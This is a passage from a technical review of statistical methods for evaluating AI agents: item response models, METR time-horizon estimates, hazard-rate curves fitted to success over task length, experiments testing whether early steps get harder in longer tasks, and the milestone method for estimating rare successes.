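Predictions for new pairings of model and software come close to the upper limit, provided both have appeared separately in the data. Predictions for new tasks are weaker, and those for new benchmarks are weaker still. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes difficulty prediction as untested for interactive and multi-step tasks. The coding results are a first test, but they cover the difficulty of whole tasks, not of individual steps.

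An AUC of 0.93 also doesn't show that the predicted probabilities are accurate enough to multiply along a chain. The AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

Adding the two abilities works only if the software helps all models about equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as companies train models together with specialised software. Results from ExeWorldBench already give some reason to doubt it, since GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less on long sequences when it worked through Codex. If a model always runs in its maker's software, researchers can estimate only the sum of the two abilities.

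The analysis uses one result per agent for each task. When an agent had attempted a Terminal-Bench task several times, the researchers counted the task as a success if at least half of the attempts succeeded. This makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five attempts per task, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would be credited with 94% of the tasks. The researchers also repeated their predictions for new tasks, treating every attempt as an independent trial, and reached the same conclusions. However, this method overstates the evidence if attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

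### Tests of local independence

Li and colleagues checked their five question sets with Q3, the correlation between two items' results after accounting for ability. The last column shows each value adjusted for the average.

| Question set | Average Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 0.004 | 1.0% |
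| ARC (science) | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.011 | 2.1% |

The researchers conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and suggest that the dependent pairs share a template or a topic. Such pairs could also arise because models are related. If hundreds of models derive from one base model, they may all fail the same two questions, even if the questions have nothing in common.

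An average Q3 near zero is weak evidence against testlets, because most pairs of items in a large test come from different testlets. In a test of 100 questions made up of 20 five-question testlets, only 200 of the 4,950 pairs (4%) are in the same testlet. Even if all of those pairs had a Q3 of 0.25 and the rest had zero, the average would be 0.01. The share of pairs with a high Q3 is more informative, but it can also be misleadingly small. If only five of these testlets had high values, they would account for 1% of the pairs but a quarter of the questions.

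Hardy and colleagues looked for dependence between items across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They compared six statistical structures, ranging from one with a single general ability to one with a general ability plus correlated abilities for each benchmark. They then used a score test on each pair of items to estimate how much the fit would improve if the two items could remain correlated after accounting for the abilities. They repeated this on many random selections of items.

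Some pairs of items remained dependent under all six structures, and all six underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related. The most significant misfit was between items from a reasoning benchmark and items from an instruction-following benchmark. A tendency that affects many answers, such as how closely a model follows a required format, could produce this dependence.

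These findings are compatible with the low Q3 values. With data from 4,000 models, a score test can detect very small correlations that fall below the 0.20 threshold. The two studies also used different benchmarks, and Li and colleagues examined each benchmark separately. The score tests may overstate the statistical significance of the dependence because they treat related models as independent. Hardy and colleagues account for the relatedness of models in their other analyses, but not in this one.

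#### From separate questions to steps

Low dependence among separate benchmark questions is weak evidence about dependence among the steps of a chained task. A model normally starts each benchmark question afresh, so only shared causes, such as common subject matter or a formatting habit, can link the results. Chains add order dependence, meaning that the result of one step can affect the results of later steps.

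That extra dependence can be far larger than is typical of question sets. In the constant-shift example, the flight and hotel results for the trip agent of ability 1 have a correlation of 0.42 even though ability is fixed. If the agent cannot reach the hotel page without a flight and the grader counts unreached steps as failures, the correlation is 0.65.

GSM8K has the lowest share of dependent pairs in the table, even though its word problems require several steps of reasoning. The grader records only one result for each problem, so a mistake in the first calculation that ruins the rest counts as a single failure. Q3 can therefore measure dependence between problems, but not between the steps within a problem.

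### Item response analyses of METR's data

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, has published agents' results on software tasks and how long each task takes people. It uses these data to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50% or another chosen level.

#### Agreement between runs

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They calculated that if an AI's success rate depended only on how long the task takes humans, and all runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task would have been unanimous (all successes or all failures). The observed share was 83%.

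Runs can agree because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, or because an AI has a particular strength or weakness on one task. To allow for both, Nguyen and Fithian fitted an item response model:

log odds of success = α − β × (f(human time) + family effect + task effect)

Here α is the AI's ability and β is a slope shared by all AIs. The function f converts human time into an expected difficulty. The family effect is the extra difficulty of a group of similar tasks, and the task effect is the extra difficulty of a single task.

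The researchers then let each AI's success rate on each task vary around this prediction, so that its runs have a correlation ρ even when the difficulty is known. If the predicted success rate is p, two runs have the same result with probability

1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

If an AI has a success probability of p = 0.5 on a task, two runs have the same outcome 50% of the time when they are independent and 80% of the time when the correlation between them is ρ = 0.6. The formula for related models also applies to repeated runs. With ρ = 0.6, six runs provide as much information about the AI's general ability as 1.5 independent ones. Adding tasks would help much more than adding runs.

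Unlike a testlet effect, the family effect is the same for every AI. It can represent a family of tasks being harder for all AIs, but not one AI's particular weakness in that family. The correlation ρ is closer to a testlet effect, with the repeated runs as the items. Neither term describes the steps within a run, because each run has a single result.

The analysis also changes what a time horizon means. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new estimates predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight-line version did on all 12 measures. By contrast, *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applied a two-parameter item response model to several benchmarks and reported that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm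 of human time. The flat region in METR's data may therefore be specific to those tasks.

#### Typical and randomly chosen tasks

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also let each task's difficulty vary around the average for its length. This leads to two definitions of the 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the length at which an agent passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The marginal horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

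Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, and halving the length of a task adds 0.6 to its log odds of success. Half of the tasks of each length are easier than average by 2 on the log-odds scale, and the other half are harder by 2. At 20 minutes, the agent would pass a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. But it passes 97% of the easy tasks and only 35% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. It passes 80% overall when tasks are about 6 minutes long. The 50% horizon is 100 minutes whether it is defined by a task of average difficulty or by the overall pass rate, because the easy and hard tasks balance exactly at that length.

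In Moss's analysis, the typical and marginal horizons at 80% success differ by about an order of magnitude. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, the typical horizon was 21.1 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss initially argued that METR had calculated the typical horizon and so overstated what agents could do.

A METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, easy and hard together, which makes its result closer to the marginal horizon. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR had calculated the typical horizon. The two definitions still give different results, but this difference does not show that METR's figures are ten times too high.

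Its size also depends on how accurately the human times are known. METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no valid timings from people who completed them. Moss treated all times as exact, so errors in these estimates look like real differences in difficulty and lower the marginal horizon. A statistician who works with METR handled the estimated times separately and obtained marginal 80% horizons about twice METR's figures for recent models. Some of that increase probably came from how the data were selected. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in human times would raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, with a plausible range of 0% to 50%.

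### Data for a testlet model of agents

None of these analyses fits a testlet or sequential model to the separate steps of agents' runs. Such a model would need several terms that whole-task results cannot separate. For a step that the agent has reached, one version is

log odds of passing = θ(model) + θ(software) − b(step) − γ(environment) − κ(chain) − λ(run) + d(earlier results)

The terms γ and κ are an agent's lasting weaknesses in one environment and on one chain. The term λ is bad luck that affects a whole run, and d is the effect of earlier steps. To estimate all of them, an evaluator would need the following data:

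| Data | What it separates |
|---|---|
| The result of every step, with unreached steps marked | Hard steps from steps that few runs reach |
| The reason each run stopped | Failures from time limits, crashes and deliberate stops |
| Several chains in each environment | Weakness in an environment from weakness on one chain |
| Several runs of each chain | Lasting weakness from luck in one run |
| The same models in different software | The model's ability from the software's |
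| Some runs that start midway, with randomly assigned correct or incorrect inputs | The effect of an earlier step from a shared cause |

If an environment has only one chain, γ and κ always occur together, so the data determine only their sum. The chains should also differ in content. In APIFlow-Bench, the longer chains in a world begin with the same jobs as the shorter ones, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of non-overlapping chains would.

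The reason a run stopped matters because a time limit can end it even when every step so far was correct. The next step has not failed, but its result may not be missing at random, because a struggling agent often works more slowly and is more likely to run out of time.

A modest version of this design could have 20 agents, ten environments, three chains per environment and five runs per agent on each chain, for 3,000 runs in total. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for an average agent to complete the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At that cost per task, the 3,000 runs would cost about $2,000 to $3,000, though long chains would probably cost more. The number of sufficiently different agents may limit the design more than the budget does.

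Publishing detailed results would let other researchers fit and compare item response models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks should release each item's content, the test conditions, the responses and the scores. They have started a repository called OpenEval for this purpose. For chained tasks, these records would have to cover each step as well as the final result.

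Detailed records also help evaluators find faulty graders. Land and Bikel searched for questions on which stronger models agreed less often with the official answer, and a language model judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious ones to be mislabelled. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K contain errors. In a test of separate questions, each error affects one result, but if step graders were faulty at the same rate and independently of each other, 84% of 20-step chains would contain at least one faulty check.

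## What success curves over task length can show

Several researchers have used METR's data to study how the risk of failure changes during a run, although the data record only whether each run succeeded. They plot success rates against task length and read the result like a survival curve in medicine, which shows the share of patients still alive after a given time. But a medical study follows the same patients throughout, whereas METR's short and long tasks are different tasks.

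### How METR calculates time horizons

METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. These professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new contractor, not for somebody who knows the project. When an agent succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than a person.

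METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but about 71 minutes if β is 0.6. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate the fit. It computes confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling families, then tasks within them, then runs.

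METR's long tasks resemble chained tasks, although METR scores only the final result. A typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

#### The latest figures

METR's suite grew from 170 tasks in version 1.0 to 228 in version 1.1. None takes a human more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on version 1.1, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

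Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the horizon. The survival analyses of METR's data described below all use the older task suites.

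Individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In one test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

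### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve with only one parameter. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount T, the agent's half-life:

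P(success) = (1/2)^(t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate. This is the product rule with equal steps, except that task length is measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

The half-life is also the 50% horizon, and the horizon for any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times as long. This factor is 0.32 at 80%, 0.15 at 90% and 0.0145 at 99%. The agent with a half-life of one hour could therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a human 52 seconds or less.

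Ord compared this curve with METR's for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, and overall the two fitted about equally well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was below the predicted 0.32, but within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

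A constant hazard fit the human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would predict success on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting errors, but also that the graph may average over people of different ability. He warned in a footnote that averaging could also affect the agents' curves if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

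### Evidence for falling hazards

In February 2026, Ord revised the half-life model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^w)

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis, and the hazard shape w determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is proportional to t^(w − 1), so it stays constant when w is 1, rises when w is above 1 and falls when w is below 1. At w = 0.6, it falls by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

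Hamilton's estimates of w were below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. The estimates for AI models changed little as models improved. Ord concluded that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, so agents do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, the curves give:

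| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 400-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 32 minutes | 87 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, w = 0.6 | 15 minutes | 5 seconds | 20% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 18 minutes | 19 seconds | 25% |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve are hard to tell apart in the middle, where most of the data lie, but they differ widely at high reliability. Ord notes that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. METR's curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve more plausible a priori. He regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

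### How unequal tasks imitate a falling hazard

Ruiqi Zhao examines the conclusion about falling hazards in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and shows that success curves alone cannot support it, for the reason given in Ord's footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Within each kind of task, the hazard is constant.

| Human time | Harder tasks | Easier tasks | All tasks | Prediction from the one-hour result |
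|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 84% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 71% | 48% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 50% | 28% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 25% | 13% | 4% |

The last column applies a single constant hazard to all tasks. The actual average falls more slowly. It drops 29% from one hour to two, but only 18% per hour between four and eight hours. This happens because nearly all the remaining successes by eight hours are on the easier tasks, the same selection among survivors that made pass rates rise along a chain. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour averages has w = 0.79, even though the hazard does not fall in any task.

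Tasks of similar length differ a great deal in how reliably an agent completes them. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same constant hazard, the agent would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

#### How much the curve rules out

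Zhao describes these differences with a frailty, an unobserved difficulty Z that multiplies the hazard in every run of a task:

P(success | Z) = exp(−Z(t/s)^w)

The success curve is an average over tasks with different values of Z. Zhao proves that any within-task hazard shape w of at least β can produce METR's curve with slope β, if Z has the right distribution. If the average curve is a Weibull curve, its shape is also only a lower limit for w. Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls (w = 0.6), stays constant (w = 1) or rises steeply (w = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks of unequal difficulty with a constant hazard, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

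The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon determines whether METR's curve is compatible with constant hazards. If the ratio is at most a quarter, β is at most 1, and a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly. If the ratio is higher, only rising hazards can produce the curve within this model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which puts it almost exactly at the boundary.

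METR's curve is still just as good a description of how often an agent completes a randomly chosen task of a given length. But determining whether an agent becomes less error-prone after a good first hour requires other evidence.

### Comparing one run with two

Repeated runs of the same task can provide some of this evidence. If an agent attempts a task of difficulty Z twice and the runs are independent, the probability that both succeed is

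exp(−Z(t/s)^w)² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^w)

A second run thus doubles the exponent. Making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/w) has the same effect on a single run, because (2^(1/w) × t/s)^w = 2(t/s)^w. Since this is true for every value of Z, it is also true of the average over tasks:

P(two runs both succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/w) × t)

On a log₂ time axis, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/w doublings of task length.

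The table of harder and easier tasks provides a check on the method. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed with probability 0.50² = 0.25 for the harder kind and 0.84² ≈ 0.71 for the easier kind, which averages to 48%. A single run of a two-hour task also succeeds 48% of the time. The shift is therefore exactly one doubling, so w is 1, and the method correctly finds a constant hazard, whereas the Weibull fit found a falling one.

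For an agent whose single-run results follow METR's curve with β = 0.8, the possibilities include:

| Hazard shape | Shift in doublings | One run succeeds at the 50% horizon | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.8 (falling) | 1.25 | 50% | 33% |
| w = 1 (constant) | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| w = 2 (rising) | 0.5 | 50% | 43% |

The runs agree more often when w is higher because the tasks must then differ more in difficulty to produce the same single-run curve. If the agent always passed half of the tasks and always failed the others, two runs would both succeed on 50% of the tasks. A falling hazard and a constant hazard differ by only about three percentage points here, so distinguishing them requires many tasks.

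Inferring the direction of the hazard from the shift does not require the Weibull formula. Zhao shows that the shift must be at least one doubling if the average hazard up to a given time never rises as that time increases. An estimate clearly below one is therefore evidence against constant and falling hazards. A value above one is weaker evidence about the hazard's direction, because the average shift can exceed one even if the hazard rises over part of the range.

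The method assumes that runs of a given task are independent, and that difficulty Z has the same distribution for short and long tasks. The first assumption fails if a server fault affects several runs launched together. Those runs then agree for a reason unrelated to the task's difficulty, which makes the estimate of w too high.

### The prefix assumption

Even a correct estimate of w describes a single run only if the first two hours of an eight-hour task are as hard as a complete two-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It can fail if longer tasks come with longer instructions or more files, which make even the opening steps harder.

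Suppose that an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks. At least two explanations fit:

| | Correct after 24 steps of the long task | Correct on the remaining steps | Whole long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix assumption true | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Early steps harder in the long task | 60% | 67% | 40% |

Under the first explanation, the agent does much worse in the second half of the long task than in the first half, while under the second explanation it does slightly better. The success rates for complete tasks are identical under both explanations, so no statistical method can tell the explanations apart from those rates alone. A tester can tell them apart by checking whether the long run is still correct at step 24.

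Zhao proves that this problem is general. If longer versions of a task have lower success rates, one survival curve can always be drawn through all the results, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one. Results recorded only at the end of a task can contradict this prefix assumption in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks.

Repeated runs reveal a few more such cases. Suppose an agent always passes half of the 24-step tasks and never passes the other half, but passes every 48-step task in half of its runs. Its average success rate is 50% at both lengths. But under the prefix assumption, an agent that never completes the first 24 steps of a task cannot complete all 48, so there should be some 48-step tasks that it never passes. The more likely violation is that early steps are harder when they belong to a longer task, and this usually produces no such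 contradiction.

A hazard that depends on total task length distorts the estimated hazard shape. If the hazard is constant within each run but grows in proportion to the square root of the task's total length t, the failures accumulated over a whole task grow as t × t^0.5 = t^1.5. Data from the end of tasks then give w = 1.5, which implies a rising hazard, even though the hazard does not rise during any run.

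### Four experiments on the prefix assumption

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic in which a 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task. The model receives a starting value and two lists of coefficients, a and b. At each step it multiplies the previous value by the next number in list a and adds the next number in list b. If it starts at 3 and the first coefficients are 2 and 1, the first result is 7. All values stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic does not get harder.

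Each of the four experiments used 100 new task instances and ran every instance eight times at each length. Zhao fixed each experiment's design and main analyses before seeing any of its outcomes, but did not register them externally. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on. The fourth used gpt-oss-20b, with twice as many steps because the shorter chains were too easy for it.

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, and 573 of 800 did when it had 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. Accuracy on these steps was lower in the longer task for 65 instances, equal for 18 and higher for 17. If length had no effect, each instance's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Randomly reversing the signs of these differences produced an average as large as the observed one less than once in 10,000 attempts.

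The later experiments found the same effect:

| Experiment | Lengths | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for causes, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
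| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The recommended settings make Qwen3-8B choose words less randomly. With them, the loss in the replication was close to zero after six steps and only 2 points after 18. Most of the loss occurred in steps 19 to 24. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed in these steps when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the effect began earlier. Its failure rate in steps 25 to 30 was 1.6% in the 48-step task and 7.2% in the 96-step task.

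#### Longer lists and longer answers

A 48-step task has longer lists of coefficients and also asks for more results. To separate these, Zhao gave the models some prompts with long lists but asked only for the first half of the values. These prompts needed an extra sentence telling the model where to stop, so another set of prompts combined the sentence with short lists. The loss of accuracy on the shared steps then splits into three parts:

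| Change to the prompt | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Doubling the length of the lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Asking for all the values and removing the sentence | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

Longer lists were the largest cause of the loss for both models, although they added only 144 tokens (units of text) to Qwen3-8B's prompt. Asking for more values had a clear effect only on gpt-oss-20b. Some of that effect may come from answers the grader could not read, which occurred in 69 of the 800 runs on 96-step tasks. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total loss would still be at least 22.8 points.

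The experiments do not show how longer lists cause errors. The model may pick the wrong entry more often, or it may go wrong because it writes about 1.4 times as much reasoning with the longer lists. In the replication, 74 of the 100 first errors in steps 19 to 24 of the long task matched what the model would have got by using a coefficient one or two places away, but so did 11 of 14 in the short task. Such matches also happen by coincidence, because there are only ten possible values. Across all lengths, 68% of the first errors that Zhao could compare matched a nearby coefficient, and 38% matched a coefficient five or six places away.

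#### Chains and independent expressions

The loss might arise because each step needs the previous result. To test this, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the same calculations as separate expressions with the previous value already filled in. When given 24 expressions, the model got them all right in 99.9% of runs. It got the first 24 right 3.6 points less often when given 48. The loss on the chain was 9.5 points, which is 5.9 points larger (0.4 to 11.3).

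The comparison reverses on the log-odds scale. For the separate expressions, failures rose from about 1 in 1,000 runs to 37 in 1,000, a larger proportional increase than in the chain, which had more failures to begin with. The analysis plan did not specify what to conclude if the scales disagreed, and Zhao calls the result inconclusive. The separate expressions also required no list lookups, so even a clear difference between the tasks might not have been due to dependence. The experiments therefore show that steps become harder inside a longer task, but not that dependence between the steps makes this worse.

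#### Hazards within a run

The hazard also rose within runs, at least for some instances, in the second half of the lengths tested. If the hazard is constant or falling, the probability of being correct after 48 steps is at least the square of the probability after 24. In the pilot, the share of runs correct after 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below the average of those squares. For gpt-oss-20b, the same comparison of 96 steps with 48 gave a shortfall of 13.2 points. This check does not depend on the prefix assumption, because it compares two points in the same task.

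Zhao also estimated the hazard shape in two ways, from success on whole tasks of different lengths and from checkpoints within the 48-step runs. In the pilot, whole tasks gave a w of about 7.4 and checkpoints gave about 3.8. Whole tasks also gave higher estimates in the replications, but the gaps were smaller, and one could be due to chance. Comparing whole tasks exaggerated how fast the hazard rose, as we would expect given the prefix violation.

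These results come from two fairly small open models doing one kind of arithmetic, with no tools or changing environment. They show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not that it fails on METR's tasks. That depends on whether the tasks that take people longer also give agents more material at the start, which nobody has measured.

### The hazard shape in METR's data

Zhao then applied the two-run method to METR's public results, mainly to test whether the interval for the shift 1/w lay entirely below one, which would indicate a rising hazard. The table counts the models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes whose interval met this condition. Some versions of the analysis had too little data for every model.

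| Data used | Suite version 1.0 | Suite version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Every task with equal weight | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Tasks of up to 240 minutes | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timed conditions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Too little data | 0 of 6 |

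No interval in the main analyses lay entirely above one for any model, so the repeated runs provide no evidence of a falling hazard. Evidence of a rising hazard appears in the full data from both versions, but disappears in version 1.1 when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times or only those with estimated times. Splitting the tasks widens the intervals because each analysis has less data, but it also changes the estimates. Over all models with enough data, the median shift was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. Zhao suggests that the mix of tasks or errors in the human times might explain this, but has not established either.

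Even the positive results are often borderline. For GPT-5.2, the estimated shift was 0.45 (w ≈ 2.2), with an interval of 0.20 to 0.99. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 0.29 to 0.93 with all pairs of runs and 0.28 to 1.05 with pairs from different batches. Zhao calculated a separate interval for each model and analysis, without correcting for the number of intervals. The two versions of the suite also share 155 tasks, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

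Pairs from different batches matter because runs launched at about the same time may share a fault. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but the test would usually miss a correlation of 0.1. The correlation would have to be at least 0.26 to bring the estimate for a leading model in version 1.1 up to one. Random errors in the human times probably have the opposite effect. Adjusting for them lowered the median shift among leading models in version 1.1 from 0.52 to 0.43, though a different kind of error would make this adjustment too large.

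Other analyses of the same data agree on the direction. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the single-run horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times the length at which four runs all succeed half the time. In the frailty model this ratio is 4^(1/w), which gives a shape w of about 1.6. An anonymous paper under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 also found shapes above 1 after allowing for unequal tasks. All these methods use end-of-task results, so their agreement does not help test the prefix assumption.

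Without that assumption, w could also be above 1 without the hazard rising during a run, if tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents from the first step. METR's data fit both explanations.

Evaluators who already repeat runs could find out which applies by designing short tasks as the beginnings of longer ones and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. They would not need to run every instance at both lengths. When Zhao ran each instance at only one length, with 50 instances at each length, the test still detected the prefix violation in all 200 random splits of the replication data and in 76% of splits of the next experiment. Running each instance at both lengths would also reveal effects that cancel out on average because they go in opposite directions on different instances.

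## Estimating rare successes from milestones

Checkpoints within a run also help evaluators measure success on tasks that an agent almost never completes. If an agent solves a task once in 1,000 runs on average, an evaluator who does 1,000 runs still has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) state in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability p to within about 10% takes 100/p samples, which is 100,000 runs in this case.

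### The milestone method

In 2024, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. It divides a task into milestones, which are checkpoints that mark partial progress. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how it works. The evaluator:

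1. runs the agent from the start to the first milestone many times and records the pass rate,
2. starts new runs from a state in which the first milestone is already complete, and records how often the agent reaches the second,
3. does the same for each later milestone,
4. multiplies the pass rates.

This is the chain rule, so the result is correct on average under two conditions. The agent must be unable to complete the task without passing every milestone in order, and each stage must start from the kinds of states the agent would have reached by itself.

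Suppose the trip agent struggles on a difficult travel site:

| Milestone | Pass rate from the previous milestone | Expected passes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in | 0.50 | 50 |
| Flight booked | 0.20 | 20 |
| Hotel booked | 0.10 | 10 |
| Itinerary filed | 0.10 | 10 |

The estimated success rate is 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001. With n independent attempts per milestone, the standard error as a share of the estimate is approximately

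√(sum of (1 − pᵢ)/(n × pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the pass rate at milestone i. Here it is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09) ≈ 0.48, so the estimate is 0.001 give or take 0.0005. An evaluator would need about 4,300 complete runs for the same precision. If the four stages are equally long, the 400 milestone attempts take only as much work as 100 complete runs. The saving is therefore about 43-fold, or 17-fold if the complete runs stop at the first missed milestone.

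Højmark and colleagues prove that dividing a task into milestones never increases the variance of the estimate for a given number of attempts per stage. But it doesn't reduce the variance if one milestone contains all the difficulty. If the agent always passes three milestones and passes the fourth once in 1,000 attempts, the evaluator still needs about 1,000 attempts at the fourth to see one success.

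### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, chosen so that each part needs the result of the one before. They used agents built on two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. In a scavenger hunt, for example, the agent opens a series of text files, each with a puzzle that leads to the next file. The agent made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous milestone.

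The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value at every milestone, in order, as well as the correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table shows six of the tasks and the average of all ten:

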